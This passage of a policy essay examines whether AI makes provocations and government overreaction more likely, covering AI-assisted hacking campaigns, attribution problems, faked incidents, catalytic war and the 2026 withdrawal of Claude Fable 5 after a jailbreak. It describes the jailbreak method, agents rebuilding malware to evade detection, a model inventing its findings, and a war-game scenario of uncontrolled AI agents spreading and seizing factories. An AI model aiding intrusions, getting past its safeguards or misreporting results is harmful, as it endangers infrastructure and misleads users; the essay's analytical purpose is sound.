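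*Hacking Nuclear Stability*, by Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, used a larger set of games with 580 players to test whether a country that feared hackers had penetrated its nuclear control systems would use its weapons before it lost them. The players did not, and fear of their own vulnerabilities gave them no immediate reason to strike first. The greater danger came from players who were confident they could hack the enemy, because they planned more aggressive campaigns against its nuclear forces. To a lesser extent, players who knew their systems were vulnerable also tended to automate decisions or hand them to lower-ranking commanders, which could make an accidental launch more likely.

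Survey respondents and players have less at stake than real officials, who may lose their jobs if they appear weak. But governments have mostly behaved the same way. In September 2022 Albania broke off diplomatic relations with Iran over a cyberattack on its public services, an unusually strong response that still involved no force. The clearest exception came in May 2019, when Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said Hamas hackers were using. Israel and Hamas were already exchanging fire that weekend, so the cyberattack did not start the fighting.

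### What carries over to AI

None of these surveys told people that an AI system had carried out the attack or helped with it, so any conclusion about AI is an extrapolation. The safest is probably that deaths would still increase support for retaliation. Most voters would probably not demand a military strike if someone used AI to shut down a payment network, but they might if the same tools killed patients in a hospital.

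AI could weaken or strengthen the firebreak, depending on how people see AI-assisted attacks. If they see one as just another cyberattack, the restraint should carry over. If they see it as something new and uncontrollable, like a biological weapon, governments' long experience with ordinary hacking would do little to restrain them. An experiment could test this cheaply by describing the same attack to all participants and telling only half of them that AI was responsible.

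The research also covers force much more than other kinds of government overreaction. Carter excluded new laws, Blankenship studied repression, and the cyber experiments were mainly about retaliation. Most of this evidence would not cover a ban on freely downloadable models, a licensing scheme or a large monitoring programme. Yet these seem the most likely responses to an AI incident, particularly an accidental one. For AI, the small but consistent rise in support for security over civil liberties is therefore worrying, and it matters more than the reassuring surveys about airstrikes.

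Blankenship's finding may apply to rich countries after AI-enabled attacks, though it does not after ordinary terrorism. The United States and Britain have excellent police and intelligence services, but either country could have too few specialists to work out what an AI system did and who was directing it. A government in that position would resemble a weak state facing a rebel group. It might restrict everyone who uses a technology because it could not identify the few who had misused it.

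Fear of a well-aimed response may also restrain AI-enabled attackers much less than it seems to have restrained many groups in Western Europe. The groups in Carter's data became much more cautious once they expected to lose a few members, but someone who uses AI from another country, under a false name, may expect no such losses.

Finally, ignored provocations could be even harder to count with AI. Carter could count attacks that drew no response because they had been recorded, usually from news reports. A bombing is hard to hide, but a company can fix a security flaw without telling anyone, and a failed attempt to stage an AI incident may look like an ordinary software fault. A list of publicly known AI incidents would therefore tend to omit those that caused the least alarm, making governments seem more reactive than they are.

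## Does AI make provocation easier? Cheap attacks, uncertain blame and faked incidents

Most of the attacks in that research took place before AI models could break into a network or fake a minister's voice. AI might make provocation easier by reducing the resources needed for an alarming attack, by hiding who was behind it, or by letting someone fake an incident. It might also help outsiders set two states against each other. The evidence is strongest for attacks needing fewer resources and weakest for wars started by outsiders.

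### The cost of an alarming attack

Suppose a group values provoking a government overreaction at $10 million. If each attempt costs $500,000, it needs at least a 5 percent chance of success to be worthwhile. If AI cuts the cost to $50,000, a 0.5 percent chance is enough. Some attempts that were previously not worth the money become worthwhile, even though the government is no easier to provoke.

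In September 2025 Anthropic detected a hacking campaign that showed how much labour AI could save. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how a group sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps, but Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the work. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded. The hackers had to check Claude's results because it exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example reporting passwords that did not work.

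This case doesn't show that AI helps weak groups, because state-backed hackers could already have run such a campaign with more staff. They were also spying, so they had good reason to avoid alarming anyone.

Anthropic published better evidence a year later in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a lone French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, news media and think tanks, and took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. The activist ran the campaign for a month on AI access stolen from Anthropic's customers. In another, a Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates targeted roughly fifty organisations and found more than a dozen possible new security flaws in one month. Some attackers now have AI agents retest each finding before anyone relies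 on it, which should reduce the problem of invented results.

Anthropic also analysed 832 accounts it had banned for hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that the most dangerous users now stood out for how well they organised AI agents to work together, rather than for their technical skill.

Anthropic chose the cases in its September report because they were notable, and it says they aren't typical. They mostly involve theft, which is less frightening than a power cut, but the surveys on cyberterrorism suggest that a leak of sensitive data can sometimes alarm the public too.

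An attack on a water supply is closer to what a provocateur would want. SecurityWeek reported that in January 2026 an unidentified hacker used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models to break into a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. The hacker had shown no expertise in industrial equipment but found a possible route to the utility's controls within hours of entering its office network, according to *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk*, a notice from WaterISAC, which water utilities use to share security information. The attempt to reach the controls failed, according to Cybersecurity Help's *Hackers target Mexican water utility in AI-driven campaign*.

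Six months later, hackers did disrupt water supplies in the United States. CSIS's *The Cyberattacks on the U.S Water Sector and the Iran Question*, a commentary from a Washington think tank, reports that the attacks affected at least 100 municipalities in at least 12 states. In some towns the water pressure changed and officials told people to boil their water as a precaution. But the attackers exploited basic weaknesses, such as default passwords and control equipment that anyone could reach over the internet. Nothing in the CSIS account suggests they needed AI.

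AI may matter more in the next wave. In August the NSA (2026) and other agencies warned that hackers were using AI-generated tools to prepare attacks on a common type of industrial controller. Experts quoted in Axios' *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (2026) said that AI was reducing the time and expertise hackers needed to break into such systems, but not fundamentally changing how they did it. Geller (2026) reported in *Iran-linked hackers renew targeting of water, energy utilities* that by December the hackers had returned to water and energy utilities with greater capabilities. So far, AI has mostly made it easier to attack targets that were already easy to attack. It would help provocateurs more if it gave them access to well-defended targets, but there is much less evidence that it does.

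Defenders benefit from AI too. Anthropic's investigators relied heavily on Claude to analyse the data from the 2025 campaign. But it is hard to tell whether attackers or defenders gain more. Anthropic's 2026 report describes a group with apparent links to Russian intelligence whose AI agents automatically rebuilt its malicious software whenever a security product detected it. Security companies could once slow attackers down by publishing a new way to detect their tools, but this may now delay them only briefly.

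Some of the best defences need no AI. In Minnesota and other states, utilities quickly switched to manual controls and backup water. CSIS thinks this prevented floods and contamination and made it harder for the attackers to exaggerate what they had done. A provocation needs an alarmed public, so keeping the water running defeats most of its purpose.

Cheap attacks may also be less provocative. Kydd and Walter treat terrorism as costly signalling, and on that view an attack that almost anyone could carry out is weak evidence that the enemy is powerful. A government that knows a student with an AI model could have done the damage has less reason to panic. But it may not know this, especially if its investigators still assume that only a state could carry out a sophisticated attack.

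### Working out who did it

For decades, investigators tended to attribute sophisticated attacks to states and crude ones to amateurs or petty criminals. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* explains that AI makes this rule less reliable, because small groups can now run campaigns that used to need many skilled people.

A calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose investigators initially think that a state and a criminal gang are equally likely to be behind an attack. In the past, 60 percent of attacks by states but only 5 percent of attacks by gangs were as sophisticated as this one. The probability that a state did it is then:

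0.60 ÷ (0.60 + 0.05) ≈ 92 percent

If AI raises the figure for gangs from 5 to 50 percent, the probability becomes:

0.60 ÷ (0.60 + 0.50) ≈ 55 percent

Investigators who kept using the old figures would be almost certain of something that was little better than a coin toss.

Stolen accounts make attacks even harder to attribute. When hackers use someone else's account to access an AI model, their activity appears to come from the account's owner, so an innocent company could become a suspect.

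On the other hand, people who use a commercial AI model leave records with the company that runs it. Anthropic learned the nickname and native language of one member of the Russian-linked group. It also learned that one of the Chinese students had been an intern at a security company and was applying for a hacking job at another. But someone who runs a downloaded model on a private computer leaves no such records, and the Monterrey hacker remained unidentified despite using two commercial models.

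The American water attacks show how a government may respond while blame is uncertain. The Minnesota attacks took place on July 26 and 27, 2026, while the United States was at war with Iran. By July 30, investigators had concluded that Iranian hackers were probably responsible (Washington Examiner, *Officials say Iran was likely behind cyberattack targeting Minnesota water systems*, 2026). A group with suspected links to Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed the attacks. President Trump instead blamed Minnesota and called its officials "grossly incompetent" (Schneier, *Iran Cyberattacks Against Minnesota Water Systems*, 2026). By August 12, the government still had not officially named a culprit (OPB, *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front in the Iran war?*, 2026).

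CSIS suggests that Trump may have deliberately played down Iran's role to protect negotiations with Tehran. If so, uncertainty helped him avoid escalating. That fits Carter's finding that Western European governments used force less often when they did not know who had attacked them. CSIS also thinks that calling the attacks an escalation would have helped the attackers, whose main aim was to spread fear. But it thinks the United States probably retaliated privately with cyberattacks, so the response may have been less restrained than it appeared.

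Even naming the right country might not settle who was responsible. CSIS points out that the war had damaged Iran's communications and divided its leaders. Middle-ranking officers could have launched the attacks without orders, or one faction could have launched them to wreck the negotiations. Kydd and Walter call that strategy spoiling, and a retaliatory strike on Iran would have helped it succeed.

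### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

Uncertainty about who is to blame may be much more dangerous when an attack has killed people and the right response depends on who did it. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, tested this with a two-hour exercise that RAND ran four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. In each run, 11 to 14 people played the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, a group of senior officials who advise the president. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

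The scenario is set 12 to 18 months in the future. A huge cyberattack hits self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, and 26 people die in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks. The participants don't know who is responsible, but they have to recommend a response and decide how to prevent another attack.

In the second half, set a week later, investigators have traced the attack to AI agents that nobody controls. The agents are spreading through computer systems worldwide and have started to take over factories, and nobody knows their goals. The participants then have to reconsider their advice.

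In all four runs, the advice in the first half depended on whom participants blamed:

| Suspected culprit | Preferred response | What it meant for relations with China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and act first in places such as the Taiwan Strait | Confrontation |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | China should join |
| AI agents outside anyone's control | Lock down networks quickly to stop the agents spreading | Close cooperation |

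Participants thought these responses were incompatible, because the United States could hardly mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking it for urgent help with a rogue AI. They therefore wanted a much faster way to find out who had launched an AI-enabled attack and whether it had been an accident.

They also wanted to know whether more attacks were coming. When they were unsure, they leaned towards more aggressive responses and towards disruptive preventive measures. A provocateur could create this fear of further attacks by carrying out a small one and threatening worse.

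Some invented numbers show why fear of another attack matters so much. Suppose only China or rogue AI agents could be responsible, and that the losses in billions of dollars are:

| Response | Loss if China did it | Loss if AI agents did it |
|---|---|---|
| Mobilise against China | 20 | 100 |
| Cooperate with China | 80 | 10 |
| Strengthen defences and investigate | 40 | 40 |

Investigating is the best choice if the probability that China did it is between 43 and 75 percent. Now suppose officials fear further attacks, which raises the expected loss from investigating to $55 billion. Investigating is then never the best choice, and the government should mobilise against China as soon as it is more than 60 percent sure that China did it. A provocateur who made waiting look dangerous could therefore trigger mobilisation without faking conclusive evidence.

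The participants looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of infrastructure and military communications, cutting off data centres the attackers might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. They doubted that the government could shut down only the systems at risk, and did not know how much a wider shutdown would damage the economy.

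In the second half, every group wanted to attack the AI agents but was unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. Every group also wanted China's help. Two groups discussed how to keep the public from making things worse, and could not agree whether to encourage civilians to destroy machines that might be dangerous.

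The exercise is good evidence that attribution would dominate the discussion after such an attack. It is weaker evidence that a government would strike the wrong target, because the participants only gave advice in a fictional crisis, and Smith and colleagues do not report how many favoured each response. The attack was also much larger than most provocations, with 26 deaths and disruption across the country. The researchers chose a scenario that emphasised loss of control over AI, so the exercise can't show how likely officials would be to suspect a rogue AI without prompting.

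### Fakes that people believed

A provocateur might not need to attack anything if a faked incident could cause the same alarm. Several useful tests of this exist, and two of the best known involved no AI-generated material.

In December 2016 a website called AWD News published an invented story that Israel had threatened Pakistan with a nuclear attack if it interfered in Syria. The story named the wrong man as Israel's defence minister. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, believed it and warned Israel on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear power too. Israel's defence ministry denied the story about a day later. An article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US military academy, treats the episode as a modern version of an old nuclear danger. But there is no sign that either country moved forces, so the harm was limited to a threatening message.

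In March 2024 gunmen killed more than 140 people at a concert hall near Moscow. The Russian television channel NTV then broadcast a video in which Oleksiy Danilov, a senior Ukrainian security official, seemed to admit that Ukraine was involved. Someone had combined old interview footage with an artificial voice. Journalists exposed the fake within about a day. Islamic State had claimed the attack, but Russian leaders kept suggesting that Ukraine was involved. They had been looking for a Ukrainian connection anyway. Russia was already at war with Ukraine, and there is no good evidence that the video changed what the Russian army did.

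India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025, and false material spread widely in both countries. In one altered video, a Pakistani military spokesman appeared to admit that his country had lost two fighter jets. Fact-checkers exposed the video within about a day, but several Indian news outlets had already repeated the claim. A fake British newspaper front page praising Pakistan's air force circulated for longer, and Pakistan's foreign minister quoted it in parliament days after the ceasefire. Much of the other misleading material was old footage or clips from video games. Neither government appears to have ordered an attack because of a fake, and the two countries stopped fighting while the false stories were still spreading.

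The remaining case was a false story about AI itself. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's head of AI testing, told a conference in London about a simulation in which an AI-controlled drone killed its operator for interfering with its mission. A written summary of his talk became world news about a week later. The Air Force quickly denied that it had run such a simulation, and Hamilton said he had misspoken and had been describing a thought experiment. Many people believed the story for a day or two, but no state acted on it.

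None of these fakes led a state to use force, which is reassuring. But the cases may understate the risk, because we only know about fakes that someone exposed. One that fooled a government completely might still be recorded as a real event. In two of the four cases a senior minister repeated the fake, so officials are not much better protected than the public.

The fakes were also unusually easy to disprove, because Israel, Danilov and the US Air Force could deny the words or events attributed to them. A government accused of a cyberattack can't deny it as convincingly, since guilty governments also deny cyberattacks. A correction that takes a day is quick enough to stop most bad laws, but it could be too late in a nuclear crisis, when leaders may think they have only minutes to act.

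Corrections also don't persuade everyone. The Modern War Institute article notes that whether people believe a fake depends more on what they already think than on how gullible they are. In 2017, for example, a fake video spread on Russian social media claiming that an American bomber had accidentally dropped a dummy nuclear bomb on a building in Lithuania. People who already distrusted the American forces there had less reason to question it.

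The opposite danger is that people dismiss real evidence as fake. Guilty people caught on video can now claim that AI made the recording, a benefit legal scholars call the "liar's dividend". Long before AI, most Algerians rejected the photographic evidence of the FLN's massacre near Melouza. A state that carried out an attack could likewise dismiss genuine recordings, and the victim's allies might then refuse to support even a well-aimed response.

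Widespread doubt would therefore make some provocations fail, but it could also lead governments to ignore real warnings. It would probably protect a government least if that government wanted to believe the fake, as Russia's did in 2024.

### Catalytic war

A fake or disguised attack would do the most damage if a third party used it to start a war between two states with nuclear weapons. Strategists call a war started by a third party in this way a catalytic war. During the Cold War, they mainly feared that a small nuclear power would draw the United States and the Soviet Union into a nuclear exchange. No catalytic nuclear war ever happened, and many experts came to regard the idea as unworkable.

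The political scientist James Johnson (2021), in *‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy*, argues that AI makes catalytic nuclear war more plausible. A terrorist group would find it extremely hard to build or steal a nuclear weapon, but might find it easier to make two nuclear powers believe that they were attacking each other. He gives three reasons in the Modern War Institute article, a shorter version of his argument.

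Modern nuclear forces collect so much data that officers may not have time to establish where all of it came from. Johnson thinks that people under such pressure tend to make quick, intuitive judgments and may take more risks.

He also worries that as military systems increasingly use AI to interpret warnings, operators may trust it too much and fail to recognize false alarms. The same systems often support both nuclear and conventional forces, so a country that detects an intrusion might wrongly conclude that the intruder is preparing a nuclear strike.

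His last reason is disinformation. In one of his fictional scenarios, a group carries out deceptive cyber operations against two rival states, and each state blames the other. One state expects an attack and strikes first, which the other sees as unprovoked aggression. In another scenario, false information about the movement of nuclear missiles spreads during a crisis, and the country that feels threatened launches an attack before it can verify the information.

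Johnson's argument is strongest for rivals that are already in a crisis, such as India and Pakistan in 2019, because leaders then expect the worst of each other and have less time to investigate. He concedes that his scenarios could end peacefully, for example if security systems detected the deception or the accused state reassured its rival. He also accepts that an attack on a nuclear early-warning system is probably beyond less sophisticated groups for now, though he expects AI to make it easier.

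The main weakness of his argument is that nearly all the evidence comes from invented scenarios, hoaxes that did not start a war, and Cold War false alarms that did not involve AI. The crisis games run by Schneider and colleagues also count against his argument, because players who feared hackers had penetrated their nuclear systems felt no immediate need to strike first.

A catalytic plot succeeds only if the deception reaches a country's leaders, they believe it, they act before anyone exposes it, and the other side retaliates. If each of these four stages had a 20 percent chance of success, the plot would have a 0.16 percent chance. AI would probably help most with the first two stages. If it raised both of them to 50 percent, the plot's chance would rise to 1 percent. That is still small, but it is about six times as high as before, and a nuclear war would do enormous harm.

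### When an extremist can push two states towards conflict

A provocateur can sometimes push two states towards conflict without deceiving anybody. Baliga and Sjöström, in *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*, show how this could work with a model of two countries, A and B. The leader of each chooses to be aggressive or peaceful without knowing how much the other leader dislikes aggression. Each of them compares the two choices, and aggression is the better one if:

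μ − c + (d − μ) × p > 0

Here μ is the benefit of being aggressive towards a peaceful rival, d is the harm from being peaceful when the rival is aggressive, c is the leader's own loss from being aggressive, and p is the probability that the rival will be aggressive. If d is larger than μ, each leader becomes more willing to be aggressive as p rises.

Suppose μ is 2, d is 6, and each leader's cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10. If nobody interferes, each leader is aggressive only if his cost is below about 3.3, so each has a one-third chance of being aggressive.

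The model can also include an extremist who wants country A to be aggressive and knows its leader well. If that leader's cost is 4, he would normally stay peaceful, because 2 − 4 + 4 × 0.33 is about −0.7. The extremist then makes a public provocation. Country B knows that the extremist does this only when it will push A's leader into aggression, so B expects A to be aggressive. B's leader will now be aggressive too unless his own cost is above 6, which gives a 60 percent chance of aggression. For A's leader, the sum becomes 2 − 4 + 4 × 0.6, or +0.4, so he turns aggressive, as B expected.

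This works only on a leader who is fairly peaceful but easily frightened. With these numbers, his cost must be between about 3.4 and 4.4. A leader with a lower cost would be aggressive anyway, so a provocation would only make B more dangerous. A leader with a higher cost would stay peaceful even if B became aggressive, and the provocation would backfire on the extremist.

Leaders fall into that range only about 10 percent of the time, but the extremist also does harm when they don't. If there is no provocation, B's leader can infer that A's leader is not one of the easily frightened ones, who would have stayed peaceful if left alone. This makes B's leader slightly more suspicious. Overall, the chance that both countries stay peaceful falls from 44 percent to 36 percent.

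Baliga and Sjöström apply this to India and Pakistan. In December 2001, militants sponsored by Pakistan's intelligence service, the ISI, attacked the Indian parliament. India mobilised for war, and Pakistan's president moved troops to the Indian border from the Afghan border, where they had been part of a campaign against militants. The attack thus relieved pressure on groups that the ISI supported. Kellogg Insight's *A Strategy for Peace* (2012), an account of the research for general readers, quotes Baliga as explaining that extremists want to draw their enemies into a larger fight and do not expect one "puny attack" to make them withdraw.

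Leaders cannot easily defeat such a strategy by ignoring it, because a leader who ignores a provocation while his rival reacts may suffer the full harm of being unprepared. The two leaders could promise to stay calm, but their promises would not be very convincing, since each would want the other to be peaceful whatever he planned to do himself. Leaders may also lose votes if they look weak. Baliga and Sjöström think President Jimmy Carter lost the 1980 election partly because he failed to deal effectively with the hostage crisis in Iran. If the political reward for reacting is large enough, the two countries cannot agree to ignore the provocation.

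In the model, a provocateur acts whenever a provocation costs less than it is worth to them. If the extremist in the example also gains 1 from seeing A act aggressively, a provocation is worth about 3.9. If AI cuts the cost from 3 to 1, nothing changes, because the extremist would have acted anyway. If it cuts the cost from 5 to 3, an extremist who would have stayed quiet can now start a conflict. Lower costs therefore matter most when they bring in people for whom provocation was previously too costly.

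Many of those people would be outsiders who know little about the leaders they want to manipulate. Baliga and Sjöström find that a provocation by someone who can't predict the leader's reaction may easily backfire when relations are calm, but is more likely to succeed when tensions are high. Like Johnson's argument, this suggests that the danger from AI-assisted outsiders is concentrated in crises.

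Debunking should work better against the kind of provocation Johnson describes than against the kind in this model, because a fake video should lose most of its power once people know it is fake. In the model, both leaders already know what the extremist wants, and the provocation works anyway because each expects the other to react. A real AI-enabled attack on a power grid could have the same effect even if everyone quickly identified the group behind it.

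The model also depends on both countries responding to aggression with aggression. If one would back down when threatened, a hawkish extremist can't manipulate the two countries in this way. Baliga and Sjöström cite studies of the Israeli-Palestinian conflict that found Palestinian violence led to more Israeli violence, while Israeli violence either had no effect on Palestinian violence or possibly deterred it. If other conflicts are equally lopsided, an extremist may be able to provoke one side into a harsh response without setting off the spiral the model describes.

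## How governments have responded to AI incidents so far

The most drastic government response to an AI incident so far came on June 12, 2026, when the US Commerce Department issued an order that led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 from all its users, three days after releasing it. The department issued the order because researchers had found a way around some of the model's safeguards, though the incident had no known victim. The US government did much less after the Hugging Face breach a few weeks later.

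### The warnings about Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, an AI model that could find unknown flaws in software and combine them into working attacks. The company said the model was too dangerous for general release. It first gave access to 12 American firms, including Amazon and Microsoft, and then to about 40 more, so they could fix their software before hackers had similar tools. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that foreign governments also wanted Mythos for their own defence.

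The Trump administration had promised to regulate AI lightly, but it now wanted to examine such models before the public could use them. By early May, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let the Commerce Department test their most powerful models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Officials also drafted an executive order with a 90-day review period. Trump rejected the draft because he feared it would stifle innovation, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former AI adviser, dropped his objections once the review period was cut to 30 days.

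Trump signed the shorter version, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2. Under the order, developers may choose to give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to qualify, using classified tests of their hacking ability. Under one clause, nothing in that part of the order authorises a mandatory licence for releasing AI models.

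The order was a mild response to a plausible danger. No attack had occurred, and the main burden on developers was a delay they could refuse. The order may even have been too weak. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, points out that it does not settle what happens if the government and the developer still disagree when the 30 days end. The administration had also cut a third of the staff at CISA, one of the agencies responsible for the tests.

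Officials had 60 days to design the review. When Anthropic released its next models a week later, the government had no agreed test for them and no threshold for calling one too dangerous.

### What set off the Fable order

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. It gave selected partners access to Mythos 5 and offered Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests for help with hacking. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, so that a user who got past them would probably still get nothing dangerous. A jailbreak is a technique for getting past such safeguards.

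Researchers at Amazon found one that week. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the technique as little more than asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws.

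Amazon told Anthropic about the jailbreak. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned it to White House officials on June 11 during a call about something else, and they urged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Bessent was leading the response to Mythos because he feared attacks on the financial system. Herrera and Nolan add that Jassy told Bessent he was worried about other companies' models as well. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

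Accounts of what happened on June 12 differ. An administration official told Axios that the government started early that day and spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down, with no explanation of the threat. Sacks said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the jailbreak, but a source close to the company denied that it had refused to resolve the issue.

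Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. The order barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company could not check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone.

The immediate trigger was a report about a jailbreak, and there is no public evidence that anyone had used the technique in an attack. But some officials already wanted export controls. Axios' *"They screwed us": Personality clashes sent Anthropic's models offline* (2026) reports that the administration had threatened to impose controls a couple of weeks earlier, after Anthropic gave Mythos to a foreign organisation that the White House linked to the Chinese Communist Party. The National Security Agency was also pressing for emergency controls before Fable came out, according to a Washington Post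 report that Herrera and Nolan cite. As with Iraq, a shock seems to have helped people pursue a measure they already wanted.

Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, disputes part of this story. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he told a House committee in July, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the order rested on the government's evaluation of the risk, and that CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, makes such assessments. The government has not published that evaluation. Even if it was thorough, it does not explain why officials let the release go ahead on June 9 and then, three days later, gave Anthropic 90 minutes to undo it.

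### The legal basis

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it now needs a licence to export something. His department had often sent such letters to companies selling semiconductors to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented.

In the letter, Lutnick said that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. But the rule he relied on covers military-intelligence users from a short list of countries, while his order covered all foreigners. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes this mismatch as odd and questions whether Anthropic was exporting anything.

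American law can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, but only if someone "releases" the technology. Fable's users send questions and receive answers without seeing the numbers and code that make the model work. The Commerce Department had treated cloud computing, which works in a similar way, as a service outside these rules. The government could reply that a rival can partly copy a model by collecting huge numbers of its answers, a process called distillation. But the rules do not count giving a foreigner in the United States the version of a program that runs on a computer as an export, even though skilled programmers can reconstruct the source code from it.

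No court settled the question. Legion, a legal technology company, sued the government on June 23, saying that each day without Fable eroded its ability to survive, according to Thubron's *A legal tech startup is suing the US government*. Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from Legion's lawyers at Spencer Fane.

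Kessler said that this kind of letter did not need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review export licence applications. That helps explain how the government could act within a day of Jassy's call. It also meant that nobody outside the Commerce Department had to check the reasoning. In a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick to provide the technical evidence and to say whether other models had the same abilities and what Anthropic would have to do to end the restriction.

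### Fear, a feud or improvisation

Officials had some reason to be afraid. Anthropic had spent two months publicly warning how dangerous Mythos was, and a jailbreak of Fable might have given anyone access to the same abilities. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes a security researcher who said that a company that keeps describing its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it. Officials also worried that China might copy the model through distillation, according to Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*.

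The best evidence that this fear was real is that the government also restrained Anthropic's main rival, OpenAI. Later in June, it asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, which a source told Axios had "Mythos-like" capability. An administration that only wanted to punish Anthropic would have had no reason to do this.

Many observers nevertheless suspected that the June order was meant to punish Anthropic. In February, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models, and the Pentagon had declared it a supply chain risk. Anthropic had refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge concluded that the Pentagon's designation was an unconstitutional abuse of power. Fortune (2026) reported that Sacks, who had called the company "woke", denied that the June order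 was related to the Pentagon dispute.

Distrust could have affected the decision even if no official wanted revenge. Anthropic told officials that the jailbreak was minor and that other models could do the same things. Officials who already thought the company careless or hostile would have been less likely to believe these claims. One source familiar with the government's thinking complained of a "lack of seriousness" at Anthropic and said that fixing the problem or pausing access would have prevented the order.

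Improvisation explains the form of the government's response better than fear or hostility does. Anthropic says the government helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before release, and a source close to the company told Axios that officials raised no objection to the launch. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision arbitrary because it followed no formal tests or agreed thresholds. Axios similarly reported that the government was struggling to keep up with the technology and had hastily used a blunt measure instead of a precise one.

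Officials most likely acted out of fear, and they most likely acted so broadly because they lacked rules. The feud's effect is harder to isolate because no one knows how the same officials would have treated the same report about an OpenAI model. Much of the evidence on all three explanations also comes from anonymous people with an interest in blaming the other side.

### Weighing the order

On June 26, the Commerce Department let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). It lifted the remaining controls on June 30, after 18 days, and Anthropic made Fable available again the next day.

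Nobody has published a total cost. Anthropic warned in its share prospectus that similar actions could significantly harm it, but Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) gives no figure for the losses. In a pessimistic case modelled by the forecasting company FutureSearch, Anthropic's expected market value was about $627 billion during the ban and about $720 billion after it ended. FutureSearch's central estimate, also modelled, stayed near $1.1 trillion. Anthropic's losses also differ from society's, because customers who switched to OpenAI increased that company's revenue.

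The order was indiscriminate, though not necessarily disproportionate, because it also harmed people who had nothing to do with the dispute. Companies lost a tool they had begun to rely on, and allied countries lost help in finding their own security flaws. The order undercut the administration's programme to sell American AI abroad, according to Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026).

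The benefit of withdrawing Fable depends on what the jailbreak added to the tools that hackers already had. Anthropic tested the examples in Amazon's report on other models. Several less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit one. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read the report, told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of line with what the report described. If they are right, withdrawing Fable did almost nothing to stop attackers from using this technique.

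Officials could still have feared that a more serious jailbreak would follow. Suppose the order cost society $600 million over 18 days, and the attack officials feared would have done $600 billion of damage to the financial system. The order would then break even if it reduced the chance of that attack during those days by 0.1 percentage points. But the order also took Mythos 5 away from people who were using it to find and repair flaws, which could have made an attack more likely.

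The same invented numbers can show whether officials should have taken three days to check. Suppose that, if their fear was justified, the order would reduce the chance of the attack by five in a thousand, which is worth $3 billion. Waiting three days would lose a sixth of that benefit, or $500 million, but would also save $100 million in costs. If their fear was mistaken, waiting would avoid the whole $600 million. The comparison is therefore:

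Net loss from waiting if the fear was justified: $500 million − $100 million = $400 million

Net saving from waiting if it was mistaken: $600 million

Waiting is better unless officials are more than 60 percent sure that their fear is justified. This assumes three days of testing would show whether it is, which is plausible for a technique that testers could try on several models at once.

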